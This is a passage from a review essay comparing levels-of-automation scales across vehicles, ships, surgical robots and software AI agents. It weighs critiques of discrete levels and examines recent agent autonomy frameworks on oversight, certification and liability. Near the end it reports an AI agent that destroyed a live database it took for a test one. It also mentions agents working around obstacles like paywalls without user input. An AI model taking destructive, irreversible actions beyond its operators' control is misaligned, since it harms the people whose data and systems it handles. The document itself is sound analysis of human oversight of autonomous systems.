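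Level 3 is harder to defend as a category. Its three robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles, so a serious error would have very different consequences with each. Lee and colleagues accept that the levels don't fully capture risk, which depends on the procedure.

The review also can't show that graders agree. One researcher screened all the records, and the paper doesn't describe a second person grading the robots independently. Other sources do disagree with it:

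- Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One, which mills bone, at Level 3.
- *Surgery 4.0*, a paper from 2026, puts robotic bone milling at Level 4.
- The FDA's position is that none of the robots it has cleared has any autonomy.

*Surgery 4.0* describes a robot that carries out a programmed sequence after the surgeon validates a plan. By Lee and colleagues' definitions, that robot could even be Level 2 if it did not help to make the plan. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes international guidance that might avoid some of this disagreement, because it has separate categories for who generates, selects, executes and monitors an option. Two graders who can't agree on a level might still agree that the surgeon selects the plan and the robot executes it.

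Readers can also misunderstand the levels. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, repeats the finding that 6% of cleared robots are at Level 3 but gives suturing as an example of what they can do, although none of the three robots sutures. This is one mistake in one paper, and there seems to be no survey of whether surgeons know what each level requires of them.

### Cars

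Researchers have studied drivers' understanding far more, but mostly through product names. *What's in a name?* (2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey that asked 2,005 US drivers what would be safe to do while a system was driving. Each driver heard two of five system names, chosen at random, without the manufacturer. All five belonged to Level 2 systems, so the right answer was always to keep watching the road.

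InsideEVs' *Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot* reports that 48% of people asked about a system called "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% for "ProPILOT Assist" and 27% for "Super Cruise". About 800 people judged each name, and the names were assigned at random, so the 21-percentage-point gap between "Autopilot" and "Super Cruise" must be due to the names rather than chance.

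The drivers also mixed up which system was hands-free. Tesla's manual called Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature", as Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Autopilot System Confuses Drivers About Extent of Automation* (2019) reports, while Cadillac designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving. Both systems are Level 2, which requires drivers to supervise but doesn't specify whether they must keep their hands on the wheel.

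AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion* reports a separate survey of 1,003 US drivers by the motoring association AAA, in which 40% expected systems with names such as Autopilot or Pilot Assist to drive the car by themselves. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes the same mistake even among regular users. The owners of different brands in the IIHS survey also differed in age and sex, so it can't isolate the effect of a system's name.

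These surveys show that names mislead people, but nobody was asked about "Level 2", so the surveys can't show whether drivers would understand it any better.

Experts sometimes get the levels wrong too. The National Academies' summary of the road scale lists automatic emergency braking, a common feature, as an example of Level 1, although SAE gives it no level. The same table labels both high and full automation "Level 5", which is probably a misprint.

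Even so, the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters, because a driver may stop watching the road at Level 3 and above. Few private cars have reached Level 3, and Mercedes-Benz and BMW are pulling back from it. For most car buyers, the road scale therefore has the same weakness as the surgical one, in that nearly everything on sale is near the bottom.

### A verdict on each scale

The rail grades have worked best, partly because there were already systems for them to describe. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* reports that the grades were written long after the first GoA2 and GoA3 systems were running. EASA's levels and the top surgical levels were written mainly for machines that did not yet exist.

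| Scale | Agreement | Understanding | Real differences | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail grades | Some doubt between GoA3 and GoA4 | No evidence | Yes, on metros | Works well on closed tracks |
| Ship degrees of 2018 | Poor for ordinary ships | Poor | No evidence | Unsuitable for describing ships |
| MASS Code modes | No evidence | Some reporters still expect degrees | No evidence | Too new to judge |
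| EASA AI levels | No evidence, but one unclear boundary | No evidence | No known approvals | Untested |
| FAA categories and JARUS levels | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Untested |
| ALFUS | No evidence | Readers kept only the simple modes | Yes in principle | Informative but too laborious |
| Medical robot levels | Poor for bone milling | One clear error, no survey | Few, with 86% at Level 1 | Useful for tracking the field, weak for comparing robots |
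| Road levels | Some expert errors | Product names mislead; numbers untested | Yes between Levels 2 and 3, less within Level 2 | Useful to regulators, poor as a guide for drivers |

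## Should discrete levels be abandoned?

In July 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the military stop using levels of autonomy. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) reports that the task force's members, who included retired officers, technologists and academics, unanimously found the definitions irrelevant to the real problems of using unmanned systems. They also thought the military had wasted time and money on reconciling competing terms.

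The task force proposed asking three questions about each design instead: which people in the chain of command it serves, how work passes between people and machines during a mission, and what trade-offs the designers have made. One such trade-off is that a drone that follows its planned route very efficiently may perform poorly when the plan changes. Bornstein repeated the recommendation to defence companies three years later in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015), so the advice had at least some influence.

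Critics of levels make five main arguments. Some of them count against any scale, while others count only against particular ways of using one.

### One number for several dimensions

Bradshaw and colleagues point out that in everyday use "autonomy" can mean either self-sufficiency (the ability to take care of oneself) or self-directedness (freedom from outside control). NASA's early Mars rovers had more ability than freedom. A mistake on Mars would have been so serious that a large team of engineers micromanaged them. A machine with more freedom than it can handle is much more dangerous, but a single autonomy level may not distinguish the two cases.

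One reply is that a level only has to measure one thing. In *Road Transport Automation as a Public–Private Enterprise*, a paper for a 2015 symposium, Shladover and Bishop describe automated driving in three dimensions: the system's goals, the roles of the driver and the machine, and the complexity of the environment. They use levels only for the roles and call them a "useful simplification" that helps people agree on what a system must be able to do.

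This is a good reply, because a scale isn't faulty for leaving out something it wasn't meant to measure. But the reply justifies levels only as a measure of roles. A buyer who treats the level as an overall score makes the same mistake as one who looks only at the average of a drone's three ALFUS scores.

### The ladder

Numbering the levels suggests that they are ordered and that higher is better. The 2018 edition of the road standard tried to prevent this impression by calling its levels "nominal", meaning that they are names and don't rank merit or technical sophistication, but few people read a scale from 0 to 5 that way.

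The Defense Science Board found that military planners had turned Sheridan's levels into development milestones, although the levels were meant to describe what a system was doing. This is a poor way to plan, because developers don't have to advance one level at a time. Shladover and Bishop cite the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, who distinguished two strategies for automated cars. Carmakers preferred "something everywhere", or limited features that work on any road of a certain type. Google wanted "everything somewhere", which meant Level 4 in a small area. If the levels had been milestones, Google would have had to build a Level 3 car first.

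The boundaries between levels may also be in the wrong places. Suppose two Level 3 cars each issue 100 takeover requests, and each driver fails to respond to five. One car switches off its automation when the time to respond runs out, so nobody is driving it. The other keeps control and brakes to a stop in its lane. The second car is safer, but its emergency stop doesn't raise its level. An extra level between 3 and 4 would fix this case, but the scale would soon become long if SAE added a level for every difference that matters.

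Replacing the numbers with words would help a little, but Germany's use of the terms "highly automated" and "fully automated" confused even lawyers, and people would probably still rank "assisted" below "driverless". The ladder argument is therefore a strong reason not to use levels as development targets, but a weaker reason to give up categories.

### What people and machines need from each other

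Levels describe how work is divided between the machine and the person. Bradshaw and colleagues object that machines rarely replace people so neatly, because automation can also create new work, as Parasuraman and colleagues had noted. Around 2012, for example, supporting a single combat air patrol by "unmanned" aircraft could take about 170 people.

People and machines also have to keep each other informed. A drone that changes its route without telling its pilot may fly well but be very hard to work with. Another drone at the same level of autonomy could make the same decisions but show the pilot the new route and the reason for it.

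This is the starting point of *coactive design*, a method developed by Johnson and colleagues. According to *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019), designers who use it study how the person and the machine will depend on each other before deciding what to automate. They need to know what each can do and how work will flow between them, and they can refine the design with prototypes.

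The argument is a little unfair to Sheridan and Verplank, whose list grades whether and when the computer tells the person what it is doing. It applies better to the road levels, which don't grade how well a car explains what it is doing. For designers, this argument is probably the most serious of the five, because a team that has chosen a level still has most of its design work to do. It matters less to a court that only needs to know who was supposed to be driving.

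### Different functions at different moments

The division of work can change within minutes. Shladover and Bishop imagine a car that drives at Level 3 on the motorway but drops to Level 2 for each lane change.

Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites a 2013 report to the FAA on several airlines that had written rigid levels of automation into their policies and later dropped them. Pilots could switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, so the combinations couldn't all be ranked in a single order. The airlines instead let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation.

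Shipping is now having a similar dispute. A month after IMO adopted the MASS Code, which describes ships by functions and modes, Shipping Australia published an article by Shahbakhsh (2026), *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*. Shahbakhsh argues that the old four degrees are holding the Code back because they make a ship's autonomy look more fixed than it is. A ship's degree doesn't specify who has authority as it approaches port, how control passes between ship and shore, or what happens if the link fails, all of which people who deal with the ship need to know.

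The article doesn't describe a case in which the degrees led to a bad decision, but the confusion over insurance declarations makes its concern believable. Shahbakhsh also admits that the degrees gave the industry a common starting point. The proposed replacement is much less handy because it is a list of 15 topics to examine, from the concept of operations to connectivity and emergency response.

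A simpler solution is to grade each function separately, as the JARUS levels for drones do. In the slides *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, sets a level for each function and lets it change as needs change. *Not all or nothing, not all the same* describes how European air traffic researchers did something similar when they tried to classify automation in practice. This argument therefore rules out a single label for a whole ship or aircraft, but not a level for each function.

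Jamieson and Skraaning see a drawback in this solution. If every function has its own level and the levels keep changing, each system becomes a unique case, and it is hard to draw general lessons for designers. That matters more to researchers who want to predict how people will perform than to an operator who wants to know how one particular ship works.

### The missing conditions

Bradshaw and colleagues use a thermostat to show that even a simple machine can be very autonomous if its task is narrow enough, such as controlling the temperature of a living room, but that it may fail outside the conditions it was built for, such as in an Antarctic winter.

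The road levels have the same problem. People have used "Level 4" both for Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and for slow shuttles on separate infrastructure at Heathrow Airport. Sometimes much of the safety comes from the route. In the European project CityMobil2, engineers modified the routes of small Level 4 vehicles so that the vehicles' limited sensors would detect any obstacle in time to stop. The same vehicles would not have been safe at Level 4 on an ordinary street.

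This is the easiest problem with levels to fix. SAE already expects developers to state the ODD along with the level, and "Level 4, on this campus, below 20 km/h, in daylight" is still short enough for a brochure. But people repeat the number and leave out the conditions. Regulators could help by refusing to accept a level without them.

### Kaber, Endsley and the case for levels

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to the dispute, starting with a paper by David Kaber. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms Kaber discussed, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for outcomes and that designers should not use some levels at all.

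Kaber nevertheless wanted to keep levels and make them more detailed. Each level would describe how well people perform, how hard they work and how well they understand the situation, in both normal and abnormal conditions. As an example, Kaber revised the road scale so that the driver does more at Level 3, including monitoring the surroundings. That might be safer, but "Level 3" would then have two meanings, and drivers may look away under the current one.

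According to Kaber, Endsley replied that levels are useful but cover too few of the choices designers face. Endsley had already proposed a broader model, in *From Here to Autonomy*, in which the level is only one factor and interface design is another. The model is meant to address what Endsley calls the automation conundrum, a version of Bainbridge's point that reliable automation leaves people less able to take over.

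Endsley and Kaber published a scale together in 1999, and in 2018 they still agreed that levels were worth keeping. Kaber wanted to add more detail within each level, while Endsley wanted to consider other factors alongside the levels. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defended levels, arguing that changes to the existing model could address some of Kaber's concerns.

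Cummings was harsher and thought designers could use levels only to classify systems. Even Sheridan, whose list started the tradition, doubted that "making a science out of human-automation function allocation" was possible. He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

Jamieson and Skraaning say Kaber defends levels on two grounds, that they are handy and that nobody has anything better. They reply that a handy model is of little use if its predictions are poor. As evidence, they took the four experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis that used participants other than students, and added one of their own with nuclear plant operators. While the automation was working, performance rose with the degree of automation in one experiment, fell in another and showed no trend in the other three. Five experiments can't rule out a modest effect,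 but a designer would learn little from them about a real cockpit or control room.

Engineers who automate oil drilling came to a similar view. They had discussed levels of automation over five or six meetings, but when a speaker at a 2014 workshop asked whether anyone was finding the idea useful, nobody said yes. A show of hands at one workshop is weak evidence, but the engineers were looking for practical help.

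The lack of a better alternative is a stronger reason to keep the levels as a vocabulary than to trust their predictions, which it does little to justify. People who discuss automation need shared words even if the words predict nothing. Kaber seems to accept this limited role in later slides, recommending the original levels for the earliest stage of design, when engineers decide which divisions of work are feasible, and other methods for testing and operation.

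### Why the law needs a line

Lawmakers need a threshold somewhere, even if autonomy is a continuum, as the Defense Science Board described it. A driver needs a yes or no answer about whether it is legal to read a book while the car drives itself, and a court has to decide whether the driver was on duty.

Auto Innovators (2022), an association of carmakers in the United States, wrote to SAE that consumers and policymakers persistently confused Level 2 with Levels 3 to 5. Its main concern was what each level requires of the person in the driver's seat. The association wanted a clearer line between Level 2 and the levels above it, which is a reason to keep that boundary and explain it well, but not to keep all six levels. The UK's self-driving test draws nearly the same line without numbered levels.

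### One robot, four descriptions

A hypothetical hospital robot shows what the proposed replacements would add. It carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards, planning its route, driving itself and using the lifts. Nobody watches it in the basement, where only staff go. On the wards, a porter watches several robots on a screen and can stop any of them. The robot can match a medicine to a patient's wristband, but its drawer stays locked until a nurse enters a code. If the robot gets stuck, it stops and calls the porter, whose shift ends at ten in the evening.

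The manufacturer calls this robot "Level 3" on a scale from 0 to 5. From this, the hospital can tell that the robot does quite a lot by itself but sometimes needs help.

A *two-dimensional chart*, like the one Bradshaw and colleagues propose, would plot each job by the robot's ability to cope alone and its freedom to act alone. The scores out of 10 might be:

| Job | Ability | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
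| Driving in the basement | 9 | 9 |
| Driving on the wards | 5 | 8 |
| Handing over medicines | 8 | 1 |

The chart shows a possible danger on the wards, where the robot has more freedom than its ability seems to justify. It also shows that the hospital makes little use of the robot's ability to identify patients, which may be sensible because the wrong medicine could kill someone. The chart takes more work to produce than a level because someone has to measure the robot's ability in each place. The two scales have no common unit, so a gap of three points is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

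A *function-by-function allocation* would list who does each job and when:

| Function on the wards | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Robot, with the porter watching | Robot, with nobody watching |
| Handing over medicines | Nurse unlocks the drawer | Nurse unlocks the drawer |
| Freeing a stuck robot | Porter | Nobody |

The last entry is the most useful part of these descriptions because it shows that nobody has the job of moving the robot if it stops in front of a fire door at two in the morning. Neither the level nor the chart would show this. But a full allocation of five functions across two places and two shifts has 20 entries, and somebody has to update them whenever the staffing changes.

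Even 20 entries leave out some of what people need to know. A nurse waiting for an antibiotic needs to know whether the robot is slow or stuck, because if it is stuck, someone should fetch the drug on foot. A designer using coactive design would look for needs like this one. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe a related method, *team design patterns*, which uses simple diagrams to show how people and machines share roles and coordinate.

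The third alternative is *a few modes defined by who is responsible*. PAVE's *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes* recommends categories for cars based on how drivers and organisations will use them, because the SAE levels mainly reflect an engineer's view. The hospital could use three modes: "porter drives", "porter supervises" and "robot drives". A coloured light on the robot could show the current mode.

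Anyone can learn three colours in a minute, and the porter would know immediately when to watch. The modes would also expose the night-time problem in a different way, because the robot can't be in "porter supervises" mode when there is no porter. But they wouldn't cover the drawer or how well the robot drives.

*Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, by Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, surveyed how accurately consumers interpreted the SAE levels and a plainer set of categories. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, an MIT white paper, proposes just two categories, "driving" and "riding", at least until someone shows that education can make finer distinctions clear. Level 3 is difficult to classify this way, because a person who may read but must take over within ten seconds is not really driving or riding. Calling it "riding" could encourage them to fall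 asleep.

### Which uses of levels survive

Levels are still useful for grading a single function under stated conditions. "Level 3 for driving on the wards, by day, with the porter on duty" is clear and easy to check. Researchers can also use levels to track a field over time, as in the count of surgical robots, if they grade consistently and don't treat the level as a measure of risk.

Lawmakers need one or two thresholds, and users need a few modes that make clear what they have to do. The thresholds and modes could both come from a longer scale, but neither group needs to see the rest of it. An operator who has to run the system safely needs the full allocation of functions, however long it is.

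Levels shouldn't be used as scores, whether to decide which of two systems is better, to set targets for developers or to predict how well people will cope when the machine fails. The Defense Science Board objected mostly to uses like these, and it was right about them. But its advice to drop levels altogether went too far, because a short label that answers one clear question can save people a lot of reading.

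## What do today's scales for software agents grade?

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sorts scales for software agents into three groups. Some grade how many tasks the agent can do alone, some grade the agent's role, such as tool or collaborator, and some grade the user's role. The scale by Feng and colleagues grades the user's role, and several newer frameworks have borrowed it.

### One request at five levels

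Feng and colleagues name each level after what the user does. They imagine an agent that shares the user's computer and can browse the web, run code and write documents there. The user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

| Level | User's role | What happens to the request | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes code | Start or approve every action |
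| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data | Take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the research but asks which topics to explore further and whether its sources are reliable | Give detailed feedback and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses its own data and asks only for passwords or approval of important steps | Choose which actions need approval |
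| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report with data analysis and charts | Switch the agent off in an emergency |

Levels 3 and 4 can look alike because in both the agent plans the work and still consults the user, but they differ in what the agent asks. Before writing the report, a Level 3 agent may ask the user what to include, whereas a Level 4 agent proposes a casual document in bullet points and waits for the user to approve or reject the idea.

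The levels also differ in who deals with obstacles, such as an article behind a paywall. At Level 2, the agent tells the user, who can get access or decide to skip the article. At Level 4, it asks for a password and ignores the article if it doesn't get one. At Level 5, it has to find another way, because the user can't give it any input. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for work that a person would only make worse and for closed test environments.

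A product can fit two levels at once. A coding agent that works alone for an hour and asks for approval only before it deletes files fits Level 4, but if its user can also take over at any moment, it fits Level 2 as well. Approval appears at both Level 1 and Level 4, so a grader has to find out which actions need it.

A low level on this scale doesn't guarantee human control, because the "user" can also be another AI agent. A Level 1 agent that takes its orders from a Level 5 agent could work all night without any person involved.

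### Is autonomy really a design choice?

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from both capability and *agency*, which depends partly on the tools the agent can use. An agent with only a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

These distinctions keep the scale simple, but they make an agent's level a limited guide to how dangerous it is. A Level 2 agent that can edit patient records could do much more damage than a Level 5 calculator agent, which may be harmless.

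The proposed test, *assisted evaluation*, makes it harder to keep autonomy separate from capability. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at Level 5. If not, it tries again with a user who can approve or reject its actions, then with one who can also give advice, and so on until it passes. Its level is determined by the least help it needs to reach the threshold.

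Suppose the threshold is 80%, and an agent succeeds on 55% of tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 84% with advice. It is at Level 3. If the developer then installs a better model and the agent succeeds on 83% of tasks alone, it moves to Level 5, even if the developer hasn't changed the rules about when it must consult its user.

Assisted evaluation therefore measures how little help an agent needs, which is closer to capability than to design. It could still serve as an upper limit on how much autonomy to grant. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, instead relies on observable events, such as an agent delegating a task or consulting someone. Such events are closer to realised autonomy, although the results would depend on which tasks came up.

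### Certificates for agents

Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an *autonomy case*, an argument backed by evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher. An independent body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would run its own tests before issuing the certificate.

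The developer would have to renew the certificate after a significant change, such as giving the agent a tool that can edit a database. Other agents could also read the certificate, which might help developers combine agents into teams. A team of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of Level 5 agents might be hard to steer.

Assisted evaluation measures the least help an agent needs, so it can't show that the agent never goes above Level 3. To show that, a tester would have to try to make the agent act without consulting anyone.

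Feng and colleagues also give a reason not to judge an agent's safety by its level. Suppose a Level 5 agent can earn money by itself, while a Level 4 agent can do so after one simple approval. A safety test that lets neither agent ask for help would rate the Level 4 agent safer, although the real risks are similar. For the same reason, a certificate that capped an agent at Level 4 would add little protection if its user approved everything.

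### Levels that decide who pays

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by Soder and colleagues, uses five levels to help courts decide who is liable for harm. The levels depend on the agent's range of tasks, who decides when and how it acts, and what tools and outside systems it can reach. At Levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and the user carries most of the liability. At Level 5, it pursues open-ended goals with little oversight, and the developer carries more.

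The brief is less clear about who is responsible at Level 3, in the middle of the scale. In its summary, responsibility starts to move towards developers at Level 3, but the main text groups Level 3 with the levels at which the user is liable. If a Level 3 agent orders the wrong medicine for a clinic, the user is liable under the main text, but the developer may share responsibility under the summary.

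Interface's brief draws on UK vehicle law but wrongly describes both the 2018 and 2024 Acts as using levels of autonomy. The 2018 Act relies on an official list of vehicles, and the 2024 Act has only its self-driving test. The law supports the brief's main principle, that people should not answer for driving they don't control, but it supports a single threshold rather than a gradual shift of responsibility over five levels.

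Interface acknowledges that software agents have no equivalent of the UK's vehicle authorisation, so users need to choose an agent more carefully. Otherwise, a company could give a Level 5 agent full access to its bank account and expect the developer to pay for any mistakes. The brief therefore argues that neither users nor developers should escape liability completely.

Linking liability to levels could change what developers build, which is a good argument for doing it. If Level 5 agents had to meet a higher legal standard, developers might require approval for payments to keep their agents at Level 3 or 4. The danger is that they would add approval requests that satisfy a court but that nobody reads.

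### Capability and permission

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, give each agent two grades. Its capability level, from C1 to C5, describes what it can do. Its allowed autonomy level, from A1 to A5, describes what its organisation lets it do:

| Allowed level | What people do | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| A1, hands on | Do the work and call the agent when needed | One limited task at a time |
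| A2, instructions on | Give instructions and make the decisions | Advise |
| A3, eyes on | Supervise | Act, if someone approves, the action is reversible or there is another safeguard |
| A4, mind on | Set goals and limits | Pursue a goal without approval of each step |
| A5, mind off | Set policies | Make and carry out decisions within those policies |

The capability level sets a ceiling, so a C3 agent can get no more than A3. Reviewers then choose a level with acceptable risk. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the application.

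Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use at ExxonMobil, where they work. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work at A4, but the company keeps it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year. It could work at A3 but is only allowed to advise, because a wrong decision about equipment in an oil well is hard to undo and could endanger people.

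Two grades avoid the problem with assisted evaluation, because a better model can raise an agent's capability without changing its permissions. But the ceiling doesn't suit simple automation. A basic spam filter only recognises patterns, which is C1, so it could get at most A1 and would have to wait for someone to call it before checking each message.

Reversibility is also harder to judge than it looks. Zheng and colleagues treat saving new code to a shared project as reversible because someone can restore the old version. But if saving the code also updates a shop's website automatically, customers may pay the wrong prices before anyone restores the old version.

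*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related distinction between autonomy and agency. It adapts Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy and adds five levels of agency, which grade how far an agent's actions reach. Reversibility belongs to agency because it depends on the action, not on who authorised it. For example, a sent email is equally hard to take back whether or not a manager approved it.

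### Twelve scores and three tiers

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) combines the levels of Feng and colleagues with twelve risk scores, each from 1 to 3. The scores cover the agent's supervision and authority, the systems and data it can reach, how many people a mistake could affect, and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions.

A single score of 3, or Level 5 autonomy, puts an agent in the highest of three risk tiers, so eleven low scores can't hide one serious danger, as they could in an average. For example, a decision-support agent averages only 1.42 but is in Tier 3 because it handles regulated data. ARC also calculates the average, but under its rules the average can never change the tier, because a single 2 is already enough for Tier 2.

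The rule may be too strict to separate agents well. Of ARC's seven sample profiles, four are in Tier 3, three are in Tier 2 and none is in Tier 1. Tier 2 includes even a tool that only suggests code.

Liu and colleagues admit that the scoring is subjective, and one of their samples shows how much this can matter. They give an agent that makes purchases and payments a 1 for its authority to act, the score for systems that only read or advise. Their rubric gives a 3 to an agent with full authority to execute transactions, and a 3 would move the sample agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

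### One action at a time

In medicine, Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, grade a task and an action together, within the workflow where they occur. Their five levels are:

- A0: the AI provides information.
- A1: it gives advice.
- A2: it prepares an action, which a clinician must authorise for the particular patient.
- A3: it carries out certain actions without case-by-case authorisation.
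- A4: it manages care adaptively.

An AI system that helps treat high blood pressure might send appointment reminders by itself (A3), prepare a blood test order for a doctor to sign (A2) and suggest a change of dose (A1). A single grade for the whole system would hide that it can't change anyone's medicine. Grading each task separately applies function-level grading to even smaller units, so a hospital might have to track hundreds of grades.

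Liu and Liu would also record each system's permissions and operating conditions. If those conditions no longer hold, the hospital should withhold, downgrade or suspend the action. For example, if the feed of blood test results stops, the system might go from ordering tests to suggesting them.

### Shorter official scales

Lassiter and Bent also describe a four-level classification used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The system only recommends, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement. The second and third levels are almost the same as Levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 list.

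On 24 November 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published draft legislation with three classes of clinical AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), an *assistive* system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A *directive* system can act within an approved protocol, and the provider checks afterwards. An *integrated autonomous* system diagnoses, treats or prescribes with no meaningful review.

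The draft defines meaningful review as an evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. A doctor's one-click approval of a hundred prescriptions would presumably not meet that definition. The Office has asked for comments and may change the text.

Neither classification is a technical standard like J3016, but both draw a line where Liu and Liu do, between requiring a person to approve an action before it takes effect and allowing the action to go ahead without approval. Feng and colleagues' scale has no such line, because some actions still need approval at Level 4.

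### What the scales leave out

The table applies the four-part yardstick to these scales, with "Empty" again marking a part that the levels or scores don't cover.

| Scale | Task | Human role | Fallback duty | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Empty | Operator to observer | User helps a stuck agent up to Level 4 | Empty, but certificates would state it |
| Interface | Narrow tasks to open-ended goals | Who decides when and how the agent acts | Empty | Access to tools and outside systems |
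| Zheng and colleagues | One task to a whole organisation | Hands on to mind off | People correct errors or handle exceptions up to A4 | Empty, but reviewers consider it |
| TrustX ARC | Scope of decisions and authority to act | Levels of Feng and colleagues | Empty, but one score covers reversibility | Systems and data within reach |
| Liu and Liu | One task and action | Whether a clinician authorises each case | Empty, but separate controls can suspend an action | Workflow, with conditions recorded separately |
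| OECD | Empty | Decide, approve, stop or nothing | Empty | Empty |

Only the human role column has an entry in every row. The fallback column is the weakest because it has only two entries, and both leave out most of what a fallback needs. Suppose a Level 4 agent has moved half of a company's files to a new server when it needs a password, and its user is on a flight. The level specifies that the agent should ask the user, but not how long to wait or whether to put the files back.

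The same gap exists at Level 5, where Feng and colleagues leave open what should happen after someone uses the emergency switch. Interface similarly asks what an agent's equivalent of a car's takeover request should be.

Several scales consider the environment separately. A scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, included in Lassiter and Bent's survey, is closer to the road levels. At its Level 4, an agent can do every task alone in certain circumstances, and a person oversees it outside them. But "certain circumstances" is as vague as "Limited" in the road table until someone lists the circumstances.

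### Do different graders agree?

None of these proposals tests whether people would independently give the same agent the same level. Zheng and colleagues leave differences in judgement to future work, and Liu and Liu call for an independent evaluation of agreement. Studies with similar scales give some idea of how much agreement to expect.

The closest study is *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 professionals did the same data-science task with the same agent. Two researchers then graded each session on a five-level scale of how much the person had delegated. They chose the same level for half of the sessions and were one level apart for the rest. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

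In the same study, participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed, so a grader who relied on what users say about their habits could get the level wrong.

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) report much better agreement in *You Shall Not Pass!*, with a score of 0.93 on a similar measure called alpha. They sorted software developers' survey answers into five levels using explicit rules, such as whether the AI needed approval before acting. The clear rules probably helped, but short written answers are also easier to grade than agents with dozens of settings.

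Agreement was lower (alpha 0.51) in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), where AI experts judged how much human involvement different work tasks would need. This question was harder because the experts had to judge what would be feasible rather than what someone had written.

A disagreement of one level may not matter much to a designer, but it could determine who pays if courts held users liable up to Level 3 and developers liable from Level 4 up.

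## Which features do not carry over to software agents?

Even if graders agreed on an agent's level, the level could mislead people if it relied on assumptions that hold for trains and cars but not for software. The scales for physical machines rest on at least seven such assumptions. Several are only partly true of those machines, and the methods engineers use to handle the exceptions could also help with agents.

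### The task is fixed

Trains and cars have a fixed task, whereas a general-purpose agent's task changes with each user request. A metro train carries passengers along a line, and driving a car involves the same functions on every trip, so engineers can study the task once and then test a machine on it thousands of times. One user may ask an agent to summarise a contract and another may ask it to cancel a phone subscription, and its developer may have tested neither. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that general models have so many possible uses that their risk is "intractable" to evaluate without a defined set of operating conditions.

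Setting the goal doesn't fully determine the task either, because an agent may choose its own method. A car on its way to the airport can only drive there, but an agent that has to find a meeting room for Friday could use the booking page, email someone who already has a room, or, if it has administrator rights, delete that person's booking.

Khlaaf would therefore assess a system for a chosen application. An agent that can read invoices and draft payments but has no web browser has a task almost as well defined as a train's. But it can't do much else, and people buy general-purpose agents because they can do many kinds of work. A company could keep that range by grading each job separately, so that the same agent could summarise contracts on its own but would need approval to cancel anything. Ungraded jobs would need approval too. Drones have a milder version of this problem, since ALFUS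 requires a new assessment for each kind of mission.

### The operating conditions can be listed and detected

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every situation a car might meet. But engineers can list the main conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, and a car can detect many of them with its sensors. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, argues that every AI application would benefit from an operational design domain (ODD). One of its examples, a model that looks for welding defects in images, is a good candidate because a factory can control the camera, the lighting and the type of weld.

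For a software agent, the most important condition may be hard to see. A company's test and live databases can have the same tables and accept the same commands, even though only the live one contains customers' orders. A Russian news report, Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), describes an agent that mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, with backups saving only part of the data.

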